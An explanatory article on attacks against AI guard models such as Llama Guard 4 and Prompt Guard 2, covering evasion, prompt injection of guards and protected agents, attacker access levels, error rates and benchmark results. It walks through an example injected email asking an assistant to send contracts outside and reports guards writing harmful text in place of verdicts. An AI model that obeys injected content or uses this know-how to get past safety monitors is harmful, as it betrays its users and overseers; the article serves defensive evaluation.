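# Attacks on guard models, and how far to rely on their verdicts

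## What guard models do and why they can be attacked

A guard model, or guard, is a machine-learning model that judges whether text going into or out of another model breaks a policy or carries an attack. The other model, called the protected model, is usually a large language model used as a chatbot or as an agent that acts for its user through tools such as a browser or a mailbox. The guard outputs a verdict, which is a label or a score, and the surrounding software acts on it. The guard either flags the text as unsafe or clears it as safe and lets it pass.

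Guards grew out of content moderation. In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) argued that existing moderation services suited chatbots badly because they didn't treat a user's request and a model's answer as separate problems, and because each service enforced one fixed policy. They trained a language model as a classifier instead. Developers now also use guards against attacks on the protected model, including jailbreaks and prompt injection. A jailbreak is a prompt meant to override the safety behaviour that developers trained into a model. Prompt injection is untrusted content that makes a model follow a task or interpretation its developer did not intend. Untrusted content is any text the developer did not write, including user messages, web pages, emails and the results that tools return.

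### Where a guard sits

Suppose Maria asks an email assistant to go through the morning's mail and answer her suppliers. One email, from a stranger, contains a paragraph asking the assistant to send last month's contracts to an outside address.

A guard on user input checks Maria's message and clears it. The assistant then calls its mail tool, which returns the text of the emails, and a guard on tool results checks that text before the assistant receives it. If this guard flags the stranger's email, the software drops the email and the attack fails. If it clears the email, the paragraph enters the assistant's context (the text it works from) alongside Maria's request. If the assistant then drafts a message with the contracts attached, a guard on output could still stop it, depending largely on what that guard checks for. The draft reads as a courteous business letter, so a guard that checks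 for a list of harmful subjects will probably clear it. A guard that compares the assistant's actions with Maria's request could detect that they don't match.

*LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) describes the same sequence for a travel-planning agent that opens a poisoned review page. LlamaFirewall is Meta's open-source framework for combining guards. It uses a small classifier to scan user messages and tool results. Another component, AlignmentCheck, which its makers label experimental, uses a large language model to compare each of the agent's actions with the user's goal. The software halts the agent when an action departs from that goal.

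Developers can place a guard on the protected model's input, its output, or both. According to Meta's *Llama-Guard-4-12B* model card, an input guard catches unsafe content before the protected model responds, while an output guard lets the protected model give a safe answer to an unsafe question. In some of Meta's internal tests, input filtering reduced safety violations more than output filtering did, but it also raised the overall refusal rate more.

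### Two designs

Prompt Guard 2, also from Meta, is an encoder, a small network that turns a passage into numbers and generates no text. It comes in versions of 86 million and 22 million parameters. It takes a plain string and returns a label, "benign" or "malicious", with a score. In the examples in Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* documentation, a greeting scores 0.001 and a blunt order to disregard earlier instructions scores 1.000. The model can process only 512 tokens (word fragments) at a time, so Meta advises developers to split longer texts into segments and scan them in parallel.

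The *Llama-Prompt-Guard-2-86M* card defines "malicious" narrowly, as an explicit attempt to override prior instructions, whether or not the text is harmful or the attack is likely to work. The first Prompt Guard had a broader label for injections, which Meta dropped. Chennabasappa and colleagues explain that detecting this broader category produced too many false alarms when the classifier knew nothing about the user's intent. So if the stranger's paragraph politely asks for the contracts without trying to cancel any instructions, it may fall outside what Prompt Guard 2 was designed to detect.

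Llama Guard 4 is a generative guard, a 12-billion-parameter language model that gives its verdict as generated text. For each check, the software assembles a prompt containing the task, a list of hazard categories, the conversation and the required answer format. The model then outputs "safe", or "unsafe" followed by the codes of the violated categories. The default list has fourteen categories, from violent crimes to abuse of code interpreters, and developers can rewrite them. Meta's *Llama Guard 4* documentation explains that the prompt is worded differently for checks on a user's message and checks on a model's answer. A generative guard can also produce a score, which Inan and colleagues took from the probability of the first generated token in the original Llama Guard.

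The flexibility comes from the prompt. When Inan and colleagues trained Llama Guard, they removed the violated categories from some prompts and changed the correct answer for those examples to "safe", so that the guard would learn to apply whatever policy its prompt contained. No fixed encoder does that. This design also means that text in the prompt is supposed to change the verdict.

### Thresholds and error rates

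The guard turns scores into verdicts by flagging every text whose score reaches a threshold. The invented counts below are for a guard that checks 100 emails containing attacks and 10,000 harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking emails | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless emails | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Recall is the share of attacking or harmful texts that the guard flags, here 90%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless texts that it flags, here 1%. Harmless emails are so much more common than attacks that even at this rate they make up 100 of the 190 flagged emails. A lower threshold might catch 97 attacks instead of 90, but flag 800 harmless emails instead of 100.

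Since either rate can be improved by worsening the other, researchers often fix one and report the other, as in "recall at a 1% false positive rate". They also report the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless text. Because the AUC covers all thresholds, it can be high even when the guard performs poorly at the threshold a developer would use. On Meta's own test, the first Prompt Guard had an AUC of .987 but a recall of 21.2% at a 1% false positive rate.

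Unlike these figures, the bypass rate measures how often an attacker can evade the guard by altering attacks it had flagged. Suppose an attacker alters each of the 90 flagged attacks while keeping its aim, and the guard clears 45 of the altered versions. The bypass rate is 45 out of 90, or 50%. The count excludes the 10 attacks that the guard missed from the start, because they got through without being altered; *Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text* (2026) uses the same rule. Recall over the whole set of 100 has dropped from 90% to 45%, although the guard itself has not changed.

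Xiao (2026), in *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, put a classifier that compares wording into a relay of three email agents. The classifier is much cruder than either of Meta's guards. At its default threshold, it missed 8 of 19 harmful outputs and flagged 70 of 192 legitimate replies, for a recall of 58% and a false positive rate of 36%. It flagged every legitimate reply that quoted earlier mail or reused a template. With only 19 harmful outputs, one more or one fewer miss changes recall by about five points, so the exact percentage deserves little weight.

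### A boundary fitted to examples

Every guard learns what counts as unsafe from a finite set of examples. For the first Llama Guard, Inan and colleagues labelled 13,997 prompts and responses and kept a quarter of them for evaluation. Only 166 of the prompts concerned guns and illegal weapons, and 89 concerned suicide and self-harm. The underlying language model already had a lot of general knowledge, and later guards have had more data, but the examples only ever cover a tiny fraction of what people can write.

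A guard gives each text x a score s(x) and flags it when s(x) ≥ t, where t is the threshold. Training pushes s above t on harmful examples and below t on harmless ones. The score of a text unlike any of these examples is an extrapolation, which is sometimes accurate. Recall on a test set is an average over the collected texts, so high recall doesn't guarantee good performance in the worst case. Unless the guard is perfect, some possible email x′ has the same effect as a harmful email x but scores below t. An attacker can search for such an email rather than draw at random from the test set. They need only one, and can usually try again if the first attempt fails.

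Evasion means changing an input so that a classifier mislabels it while its meaning or effect survives. It is much older than language models. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025), the US standards institute, dates early demonstrations against the linear classifiers in spam filters to 2004. Researchers later found the same weakness in deep networks for images, speech and text. Text is harder to attack in one way, because words change in discrete steps and the altered version must keep its meaning. But attackers often succeed with simple methods. NIST describes a commercial detector of phishing pages that marked 4,600 samples as uncertain. Analysts found 100 adversarial examples among them, made with simple image edits and showing no sign of mathematical optimisation. NIST also points out that widely used machine-learning algorithms lack the security proofs that cryptographers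 can give for some ciphers, so confidence in a defence depends on what testers have tried so far.

### One stream of tokens

A generative guard is also vulnerable because it receives its task and the content it must judge as a single sequence of tokens. In its documentation, Meta describes the markers between the sections of a Llama Guard 4 prompt as "normal text" that helps the model parse the prompt. The model has learned to treat these markers as boundaries, but nothing enforces them. The content can therefore affect which text the guard judges, or the standard it applies.

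The protected model has the same problem. NIST traces many of the security holes in language-model applications to the lack of separate channels for data and instructions. It compares this with SQL injection, in which text typed into a form runs as a database command. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) thinks the comparison is too optimistic. Its *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* describes language models as a technology that "inherently does not distinguish" between instructions and data, and lists detecting injection attempts among the methods that try to add this distinction on top. In remarks quoted in ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks*, the NCSC adds that prompt injection may never have a total fix like the one for SQL injection.

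Meta warns on the Llama Guard 4 model card that prompt injection could alter the guard's intended use. Chennabasappa and colleagues list "guardrail injection" among the risks of AlignmentCheck, whose judge is also a language model. To reduce this risk, they show the judge only the agent's reasoning and actions, not raw tool results, and scan that input with Prompt Guard first. This makes an attack harder, but the agent could still repeat injected text it has just processed and so pass it to the judge.

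Prompt Guard 2, an encoder, is much less exposed to injection than a generative guard. Training fixed its task in the weights, so its prompt contains no written task for content to overrule, and it can only output one of two labels. The main worry for an encoder is evasion, which also threatens generative guards.

### Which model the attack is aimed at

People use "prompt injection" loosely for three different attacks on Maria's assistant, which need different remedies. In evasion of the guard, the stranger disguises the request so that the guard no longer recognises it. In prompt injection of the guard, the email contains text that disrupts the guard's own task, so that the guard outputs "safe" about something other than the request, even though the harmful text may be in plain view. In prompt injection of the protected model, the assistant treats the stranger's request as part of its job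 and sends the contracts, which can happen even with no guard in place. More training examples may help against evasion, but they do little to separate a guard's task from the content it checks.

An attacker who wants the contracts needs a single email that gets past the guard and also makes the assistant comply. Changes that help with one can hurt the other. For example, a request disguised well enough to pass the guard may also be one that the assistant fails to follow. The bypass rate covers only the guard, so it doesn't measure how often attacks succeed. The attack success rate does, because it is the share of attacks that achieve their goal against the whole system. This rate can be fairly low even without a guard. Chennabasappa and colleagues used recorded runs of ten models on AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks, in which injections succeeded 17.6% of the time with no guard. If a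 guard has a bypass rate of 50%, attackers might therefore seldom succeed against the whole system, or they might succeed every time they get past the guard.

### What the attacker knows

Results also depend on what the attacker can learn about the guard. NIST distinguishes black-box attacks (little or no knowledge), white-box attacks (full knowledge) and a grey range between them. It further divides black-box attacks by whether the attacker gets labels or scores. This gives four useful levels for guards.

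| The attacker has | For example | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | A stranger who emails someone else's assistant | Preparing the attack on another model and hoping it carries over |
| The verdict | A user who sees which messages the product blocks | Trial and error on a yes-or-no answer |
| The score | A customer of a service that returns confidence values | Trial and error with a sign of progress at each try |
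| The weights | Anyone, if the guard is a public download | Unlimited private analysis of the guard itself |

An attacker without access to a guard model can still develop attacks on a similar model and try them on the guard. NIST cites findings that different models trained for the same task learn overlapping decision boundaries, so an input that defeats one has some chance of defeating another. Query access helps a great deal, and NIST reports that recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Limiting repeated attempts and hiding the guard's scores from users therefore offer some protection.

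The last row is the realistic one for Llama Guard 4 and Prompt Guard 2. Meta releases the weights of both to people who fill in a form and accept a licence, and Hugging Face, the site that hosts them, shows roughly 150,000 downloads a month for each. A developer who fine-tunes the guard or rewrites its categories removes only some of the attacker's knowledge. An attack is adaptive only if somebody designs or searches for it against the particular defence in place, so a tester who holds the weights but only replays old jailbreaks has not run an adaptive attack.

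### Verdicts and rules

Maria's employer could also write a rule in ordinary code that lets the assistant send attachments only to addresses on an approved list. When the assistant calls the send tool, the code compares the recipient with the list and refuses if there is no match. The stranger's wording can't affect this check because the code doesn't take it into account. This is a deterministic control, meaning a rule that ordinary code enforces without a model deciding the outcome. Code that compares a guard's score with a threshold is not a deterministic control, because a model produces the score.

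Databases have used parameterised queries for years. These prevent the database engine from interpreting any input as an instruction, according to Computer Weekly's *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection*. Language models have no equivalent internal control, so restrictions have to be placed outside the model. NIST recommends that designers treat models as untrusted components and limit the harm that attacker-controlled outputs can do. The NCSC advises controlling which internal systems an AI component can access and which actions it can trigger, SecurityBrief UK reports.

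Rules can fail too. The approved list does not stop a false statement from being sent to an approved supplier, and it blocks a new supplier until someone updates it. Chennabasappa and colleagues argue that CaMeL, a deterministic defence for agents, depends on policies written in advance and struggles to generalise across varied deployments. Deterministic checks can also miss what they are designed to catch. LlamaFirewall's CodeShield, which looks for insecure code using fixed patterns and no model, found 79% of the insecure samples in a hand-labelled test.

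A rule can supply a firm's policy, which no amount of guard training will. Xiao observes that identical transcripts can call for opposite decisions when the policies behind them differ. For example, one firm may let its assistant send contracts to outside lawyers while another forbids it, though the emails look the same. A guard that has only the transcript must be wrong at one of the two firms, however high its recall. The approved list shows whether the firm allows the email.

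## What the makers' model cards warn of

The companies that build guards know about many of these weaknesses and disclose some of them, mostly in the model card, a document published with a model that describes its purpose, training, test results and limitations. Meta released Llama Guard 4 and Prompt Guard 2 in April 2025. Both model cards include a warning about attacks on the guard itself, but neither gives a success rate for such attacks.

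### The two warnings

Meta lists four limitations of Llama Guard 4, the first three of which concern ordinary mistakes. Gaps in the training data can limit the guard's common sense and command of languages. Verdicts on defamation, intellectual property and elections may depend on recent facts that the guard lacks, so Meta recommends more complex systems for products sensitive to those categories. Meta also tested the guard mostly on prompts with only a few images. Finally, Meta warns that because the guard is itself a large language model, adversarial inputs or prompt injection could "bypass or alter its intended use".

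Meta doesn't define "bypass" or "alter," but they fit two kinds of failure. A bypass is a wrong "safe" verdict, whether the attacker got it by disguising the text or by injecting instructions into the guard's prompt. Altering the guard's use means making it do something other than classify. Inan and colleagues, who built the first Llama Guard at Meta, had already pointed out that anyone could prompt it with any text and get a continuation. They had outside contractors probe it, and they warned that it might produce unethical or unsafe language if used as a chatbot, because they hadn't safety-tuned it for chat.

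"Llama Guard: LLM-based Input-Output Safeguard for Human-AI Conversations" (December 2023) ends its limitations section with nearly the same warning about prompt injection as Meta's 2025 model card. Both give the same reason, that the guard is a language model. Meta has kept repeating the warning as it releases new versions, which suggests that it regards the weakness as part of the design, not as a bug it expects to fix.

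For Prompt Guard 2, Meta lists "Vulnerability to Adaptive Attacks" and warns that adversaries may develop sophisticated attacks specifically to get past detection. This covers evasion by someone who has studied the model, but not injection into the guard's own task, which makes sense for an encoder with no written task in its prompt. On the card for the first version, *Prompt-Guard-86M* (2024), Meta also said that attackers could apply known adversarial recipes to the model because it was being released openly. Meta left this explanation off the new card, but it still holds because the weights of Prompt Guard 2 are just as available.

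These statements are good evidence of what Meta knows and what it intends the models to do, since a company has little reason to invent a weakness in its own product. When Meta concedes that attackers may get past Prompt Guard 2, developers can safely assume that it isn't offering the model as a barrier against a determined attacker. But "may" could mean that 1% of attacks succeed or that 99% do, and finding the actual rate requires attacking the guard and counting the results.

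### Using one guard to protect another

Meta ends its warning about Llama Guard 4 by referring readers to Prompt Guard 2 for detecting prompt attacks. A developer could scan all text with Prompt Guard 2 before passing it to Llama Guard 4. That should help when an attack explicitly tells Llama Guard 4 to ignore its instructions, which is the kind of attack Meta trained Prompt Guard 2 to find.

Prompt Guard 2 does much less against evasion. Someone who rewords a harmful request so that Llama Guard 4 no longer recognises it hasn't told any model to ignore anything. Prompt Guard 2 can therefore label the request "benign", which is correct by its own definition, and Llama Guard 4 still receives the same disguised text. An injection can also affect a generative guard without openly contradicting its instructions, for example by making it unclear which part of the text the guard should judge.

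Where the developer puts the two guards also matters. Prompt Guard 2 normally scans user messages and third-party content, while Llama Guard 4 may check the protected model's answers. If Maria's assistant quotes a stranger's email in its draft, Llama Guard 4 receives the stranger's words as part of an answer. Prompt Guard 2 may have scanned the original email, but it has not scanned the draft unless the developer added a check there.

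Prompt Guard 2's model card also includes a warning. A third guard added to protect it might also be vulnerable, and an attacker who can download all three can test an attack against the whole set in private.

The extra guard may still be worth having. Meta argued on the 2024 card that fewer attacks work when they must get past both Prompt Guard and the protected model. It added that less motivated attackers tend to use common, easily detected techniques, and that the elaborate prompts that defeat a model's safety training are often easier for a small classifier to spot. Meta presents these points as experience from deployment and gives no figures. Chennabasappa and colleagues make a similarly modest claim, that adding AlignmentCheck to Prompt Guard 2 creates "additional system-level friction" for attackers.

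### Results without an attacker

Both cards do give error rates for ordinary test data. Meta reports these results for Llama Guard 4 when it checks a model's outputs:

| Content | Recall | False positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English text | 69% | 11% | 61% |
| Text in seven other languages | 43% | 3% | 51% |
| Prompts with one image | 41% | 9% | 38% |
| Prompts with several images | 61% | 9% | 52% |

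F1 is the harmonic mean of recall and precision, where precision is the share of flagged texts that are harmful. Meta used an in-house test set and averaged the scores across thirteen hazard categories with equal weight, leaving out code interpreter abuse. The averages could therefore hide large differences between categories.

Llama Guard 4 misses about three in ten harmful English answers in this test, and more than half of those in the other languages, when nobody is trying to fool it. The false positive rate is also much lower outside English, so part of the gap may come from an effectively higher threshold for flagging text in those languages. The bypass rate doesn't count these misses, so an attacker's successes would add to them.

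Meta omits results for competing guards because it trained Llama Guard 4 on a specific policy that other makers don't share. *Shieldstral 1.0 3B*, Mistral's model card for its own guard, does include a comparison. It gives Llama Guard 4 an F1 of 97.9% on the prompts in one public test set, HarmBench, and 51.0% on those in another, ToxicChat. Mistral is a competitor, and each test set defines harm in its own way, so these scores are only weak evidence against Meta's figures. But the large difference between the two scores is a good reason not to assume that a guard will do as well in a product as it did on a test.

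For Prompt Guard 2, Meta reports two tests:

| Model | Recall at a 1% false positive rate, English | Attacks prevented on AgentDojo at a 3% loss of utility |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 1 | 21.2% | 67.6% |
| Prompt Guard 2, 86 million parameters | 97.5% | 81.2% |
| Prompt Guard 2, 22 million parameters | 88.7% | 78.4% |

The recall figures come from a private benchmark, which Meta built from datasets it hadn't used in training to test the models on unfamiliar attacks. Outsiders can't inspect or rerun this test or the one for Llama Guard 4. Even at 97.5% recall, the chance that a flagged message is an attack still depends on how common attacks are. Chennabasappa and colleagues give an AUC of .98 for the larger model, while the card lists .998, but the recall is the same in both places, so the difference is probably a misprint.

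AgentDojo is a public benchmark in which an agent uses tools to do everyday tasks, such as handling email, and some of the data the tools return contains injected requests. A guard's false alarms stop the agent from finishing legitimate work, so Meta compared the guards at the point where false alarms reduced the agent's utility by 3%. At that point, three detectors from other makers prevented between 12.9% and 22.2% of attacks.

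The upgrade looks much larger on the private benchmark than on AgentDojo. Recall on the private benchmark rose from about a fifth of attacks to nearly all of them. On AgentDojo, the old model already prevented two thirds of attacks, and the new one still let almost one in five through. The AgentDojo figure is probably the better guide for someone like Maria, whose assistant works through incoming email, and unlike the private result, other researchers can try to reproduce it. However, it comes from a fixed set of attacks, none of which were written with Prompt Guard 2 in mind.

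### From Prompt Guard 1 to Prompt Guard 2

The first Prompt Guard had three labels: benign, injection and jailbreak. "Jailbreak" meant an explicit attempt to override a model's instructions or training. "Injection" was broader, covering any command that seemed out of place, such as an aside on a web page asking a model to recommend one product over all others. Meta suggested that developers check user messages only for jailbreaks, since users are supposed to give instructions, and check third-party content for both. In one example on the card, a tool result telling the user to reset a password at a particular site scored 0.969. A stranger's polite request for Maria's contracts would have fallen well within the injection label.

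In Meta's own tests, the first Prompt Guard's results varied considerably with the test data. On jailbreaks from the same datasets as the training examples, it had 99.9% recall and a 0.4% false positive rate. On jailbreaks from a separate dataset, the figures were 97.5% and 3.9%. On indirect injections from CyberSecEval, Meta's collection of security tests, recall was 71.4% at a 1.0% false positive rate. Prompt Guard 2's headline figure is also 97.5%, but at a 1% false positive rate. At that rate, the new model would flag 100 of 10,000 harmless emails, while the older one would flag 390 at 3.9%.

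For Prompt Guard 2, Meta expanded the training data and modified the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens before the network processes it. The modification is meant to resist odd spacing and broken-up words, which can leave a sentence readable while producing tokens that look nothing like the training examples. The card has no before-and-after rate for this change, which addresses only one family of disguises.

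Meta also changed the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce. The usual loss for a classifier, cross-entropy, penalises wrong labels. Meta added a penalty based on "energy", an idea from a 2020 paper about recognising unfamiliar inputs. If the network's raw outputs for the two labels are f_b (benign) and f_m (malicious), the energy of a text x in its simplest form is

E(x) = −log(e^(f_b) + e^(f_m)).

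The energy is strongly negative when either output is large. Meta penalises strongly negative energy on benign training prompts, so training rewards the network less for extreme confidence on them. According to Meta, this discourages overfitting to those prompts and improves precision on unfamiliar ones.

Meta credits the new loss with the jump in recall from 21.2% to 97.5%. The way researchers set thresholds helps to explain why the effect was so large. At a 1% false positive rate, the highest-scoring 1% of harmless texts determine the threshold. If a few strange but harmless texts score almost as high as the worst attacks, the threshold has to rise above most attacks too. That would explain how the first Prompt Guard combined a high AUC with low recall. Meta says that prompts similar to known injections now reliably get the highest scores, even in unfamiliar settings, but an adaptive attacker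 would try to write prompts that aren't similar to them.

The last big change was that Meta dropped the "injection" label because it found that objective "too broad to be useful". The card's summary presents both models as detectors of prompt injection and jailbreaks in general, but its scope section limits them to explicit attempts to override instructions. In its documentation, Meta calls Prompt Guard 2 a drop-in replacement for the first version in all use cases. That seems too strong for developers who relied on the old label to screen web pages and emails, because the new model has no equivalent. They would need another check for politely worded injections.

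In August 2026, Meta still told developers in its documentation to move to Prompt Guard 2. It listed no successor to that model or to Llama Guard 4, although it already offered Muse, its newer family of language models, on the same site. Many developers may still be using the first Prompt Guard, which had about 898,000 monthly downloads on Hugging Face, roughly six times as many as the larger version of Prompt Guard 2. Downloads are a poor measure of use, though, since an automated system may fetch the same model repeatedly.

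### The 512-token window

Both generations of Prompt Guard have a 512-token window, which holds roughly 400 words of English. A supplier's email with a long quoted thread could easily run to 5,000 tokens. Splitting it as Meta advises gives ten segments. The software would normally give the email the highest of the segments' scores, so it would flag the whole email if any one segment reached the threshold.

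Developers have to split long inputs themselves. The helper code on the first Prompt Guard card cuts every input off after 512 tokens, so a developer who passed it a long email without splitting it would check only the beginning. Scanning each piece takes little time. Meta measured 92.4 milliseconds per 512-token input for the larger Prompt Guard 2 model and 19.3 for the smaller one, on an A100, a data-centre chip.

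However, checking an email in segments gives the guard more chances to raise a false alarm. If each harmless segment had an independent 1% chance of being flagged, a harmless email of ten segments would have a 9.6% chance of being flagged at least once. Segments of the same email tend to resemble each other, so the real figure is probably lower, but the rate for long emails will still be higher than for single segments. A developer can compensate by raising the threshold, but the guard will then miss more attacks.

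The advice also assumes that an attack remains recognisable in at least one segment, an assumption researchers have since tested. It is plausible for the explicit overrides that Prompt Guard 2 targets, since an order to disregard instructions can fit in a single sentence. A segment boundary could still split that sentence, so it makes sense to let neighbouring segments overlap. The assumption is weaker for attacks whose meaning depends on the rest of the document, because the model judges each segment separately.

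### What OpenAI and Mistral disclose

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard is a pair of generative guards, with about 20 billion and 120 billion parameters, that reason about a text and then label it under a policy the developer supplies. OpenAI names two specific limitations in its *Technical Report* (2025). Classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can be more accurate than these models, and the models need a lot of time and computing power. OpenAI doesn't list attacks on the verdict among these limitations, but it did run a test relevant to such attacks.

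In this test, which OpenAI calls "prompt injection hijacking", a system message tells the model not to output a certain phrase unless a secret condition is met, and the user tries to make it output the phrase anyway. The 20-billion-parameter guard scored 0.512 out of 1, so it resisted about half the time. The larger guard scored 0.728. Both did worse than the general-purpose models they were built from, which scored 0.639 and 0.780. OpenAI found that the guards tended to do worse on tests of this kind and said more research was needed to understand why.

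The 0.512 comes from OpenAI's test of the guards as chatbots, a use it advises against, and nobody in the test was trying to change a verdict on harmful content. The score therefore can't be read as a bypass rate of 49%. But the test measures a closely related skill, because a guard must keep following the developer's policy while it processes text from someone who may want a different result. OpenAI argues that obeying the system message over the user matters less for these models because end users shouldn't be talking to them directly. This is only partly convincing, since an attacker can influence a guard without chatting with it, as the stranger who emails Maria's assistant does by writing the text that the guard will check.

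Mistral released Shieldstral on 4 August 2026 (Mistral, *Introducing Shieldstral*, 2026). It is a 3-billion-parameter guard that answers one yes-or-no question about a piece of content, such as whether the content promotes violence. The software computes a score only from the relative probabilities of "yes" and "no", so an attacker can't make the normal setup return a chatbot's answer. This removes much of the risk of altered use that Meta describes. The risk of a wrong score remains. The developer's question and the untrusted content are in the same message, separated by tags, so they share a single stream of tokens, as in Llama Guard 4.

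Mistral warns on the model card that encoded or transliterated text and very long documents can make Shieldstral less reliable. It gives no failure rates and doesn't mention prompt injection against the guard. It warns about length even though it trained Shieldstral on sequences of up to 32,000 tokens, more than sixty times Prompt Guard's window. A larger window saves developers from splitting long text, but evidently doesn't make a guard equally reliable over all of it.

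In the technical report *Shieldstral*, Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026) say they included jailbreaks and prompt injection among the categories they used to generate the guard's training data. They left both out of the test they designed for the guard, saying that external benchmarks already covered them. They evaluated Shieldstral on sixteen external benchmarks, mostly collections of harmful requests, answers and images. Some contain jailbreaks, but none is a dedicated test of prompt injection.

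## Tests on fixed sets of prompts

Outside researchers often test guards on a fixed set of prompts. They collect harmful and harmless prompts, label each one, run every guard on all of them and compare the verdicts with the labels. Nobody rewrites a prompt after seeing a verdict, so the test is easy to repeat and no guard is given harder prompts than another. The scores still depend heavily on which prompts the researchers chose and how they labelled them.

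### Ten guards on 1,445 prompts

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, ran ten publicly available guards on 1,445 English prompts in 21 categories. A guard should flag 935 of them and clear 510, according to Young's labels. Most of the prompts came from public collections of jailbreaks, harmful requests and ordinary conversations. Young added 145 new prompts, 135 of them labelled harmful. Many present a request as academic research or a corporate security check. Each guard judged each prompt once.

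All figures in the table are percentages. The last two columns give accuracy, the share of all prompts on which the verdict matched the label.

| Guard | Overall accuracy | Harmful prompts flagged | Harmless prompts cleared | Public prompts | New prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B (Alibaba) | 85.3 | 82.0 | 91.2 | 91.0 | 33.8 |
| WildGuard-7B (Allen AI) | 82.8 | 78.0 | 91.8 | 87.1 | 41.5 |
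| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B (IBM) | 81.0 | 77.1 | 88.0 | 84.8 | 46.9 |
| ShieldGemma-2B (Google) | 62.4 | 44.9 | 94.3 | 66.2 | 27.6 |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B (NVIDIA) | 60.7 | 44.8 | 89.8 | 64.8 | 24.1 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B (Meta) | 59.9 | 57.6 | 64.1 | 60.9 | 51.0 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B (IBM) | 55.5 | 49.9 | 65.7 | 56.2 | 49.7 |
| ShieldGemma-9B (Google) | 54.7 | 32.2 | 95.9 | 57.5 | 29.7 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B (Meta) | 48.4 | 21.8 | 97.3 | 51.1 | 24.8 |
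| Llama Guard 7B (community version) | 38.0 | 4.5 | 99.4 | not given | not given |

A program that cleared every prompt would score 35% overall, so the community version of Llama Guard barely improves on having no guard. Llama Guard 3 8B missed almost four fifths of the harmful prompts. The 1B version caught far more of them, but it also cleared only 64.1% of the harmless ones. A simple explanation is that the small model flags more prompts of both kinds, though Young takes the result as a sign that smaller guards can do better. The test did not include Llama Guard 4.

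The test was also a poor fit for Llama Guard. About 700 of the 935 harmful prompts came from jailbreak collections, and Meta intends Prompt Guard, not Llama Guard, for detecting jailbreaks. A role-play set-up that contains no harmful request may be safe under Llama Guard's policy. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) found the same split with a 2024 version of Llama Guard, which flagged 97.4% of plain harmful requests but 28.9% of jailbreaks.

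The wording around each prompt affected the scores too. Young tried seven prompt templates on five of the guards. Qwen3Guard-8B's accuracy varied by only one percentage point, but ShieldGemma-2B's ranged from 48.6% to 69.3%, enough to move it several places in the ranking.

Nemotron-Safety-8B gave a conversational answer instead of a verdict in 13.6% of its responses, and Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B did so in 11.1%. When a prompt asked for a sample of fake news for a journalism class, the Granite guard wrote the article. Meta warns about this "altered use" on the Llama Guard 4 card. Young considers it worse than a missed prompt because the guard itself produces harmful text, but that depends on the surrounding software. If the software accepts only a valid verdict and treats anything else as a flag, nobody receives the article. The percentages overstate how often the guards produced harmful text,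 since Young counted long conversational responses automatically and some of the published examples are innocuous, such as an account of how a company verifies payments.

### Why scores fell on new prompts

Qwen3Guard-8B's accuracy was 57.2 points lower on the new prompts than on the public ones. But about 38% of the public prompts are harmless, compared with 7% of the new ones, so a guard that labels nearly every prompt harmless will be less accurate on the new set even if it is no worse at recognising harm.

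The different mix of harmful and harmless prompts explains most of Llama Guard 3 8B's 26-point fall in accuracy. The model was right about 36 of the 145 new prompts. If it cleared all ten harmless ones, it flagged 26 of the 135 harmful ones, or 19%. Its overall totals then imply that it flagged 178 of the 800 harmful public prompts, or 22%, so its recall fell by only about three points. The same calculation for Qwen3Guard-8B gives a recall of 91% on public prompts and 29% on new ones, so the different mix explains almost none of its fall in accuracy.

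Young suggests that public test prompts may have ended up in the training data (contamination). That is plausible, because many of the jailbreaks had been circulating since 2022 or 2023. But Young concedes that the test can't prove it. Besides being newer, the new prompts mostly avoid openly harmful language, and they came from the study itself, which may have favoured styles of attack that looked likely to work.

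Some of the new prompts are barely harmful. One asks how an organisation would detect and limit a disinformation campaign, and another asks which household chemicals people should never mix. Clearing these prompts is defensible under most policies, but it counts as an error because they are labelled "harmful". The labellers agreed closely with each other, but that shows only that they applied the same standard. To isolate the effect of contamination, a researcher would need fresh prompts that match the public ones in style and difficulty.

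Fomin tested simple classifiers that used a language model's internal activations on a collection of 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets. Each dataset was tested under two conditions, once with classifiers trained on other examples from it and once with classifiers trained without any of it. The AUC was .996 when training included the dataset and .912 when it didn't. Accuracy fell from 99.5% to 79.4% on one dataset but only from 97.9% to 96.7% on another.

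Memorisation of test prompts can't easily explain this difference, because the test examples were separate from the training examples in both conditions. Fomin attributes it to the classifiers partly learning to recognise which dataset a prompt came from. Eleven of the datasets were entirely harmful or entirely harmless, so recognising one of these was enough to get the label right. A separate classifier identified the source dataset with 96.6% accuracy. Qwen3Guard-8B could similarly have learned what public jailbreaks look like without training on the test prompts. On this evidence, I expect its 91% to overstate how well it does on unfamiliar attacks, whatever the cause, though 29% is probably too low because of the doubtful labels.

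### Shortcuts that defences learn

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, looked for shortcuts of this kind using only harmless inputs, so every rejection was a mistake. They examined words common in attacks, the position of a task within a prompt, and unfamiliar topics. Only the test on words covers guards. The other two cover protected models that developers had trained further, using methods called StruQ and SecAlign, to resist injection.

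For the test on words, Li and colleagues ran the guards on 113 harmless prompts that each contained three words typical of attacks, such as "override". They then removed those words and ran the guards again.

| Guard | Harmless prompts flagged with the words | Flagged without them |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 | 11.5% | 1.7% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 53.9% | 23.8% |
| Lakera Guard | 58.5% | 47.7% |
| FMOPS | 86.7% | 78.7% |
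| Deepset | 87.6% | 86.7% |

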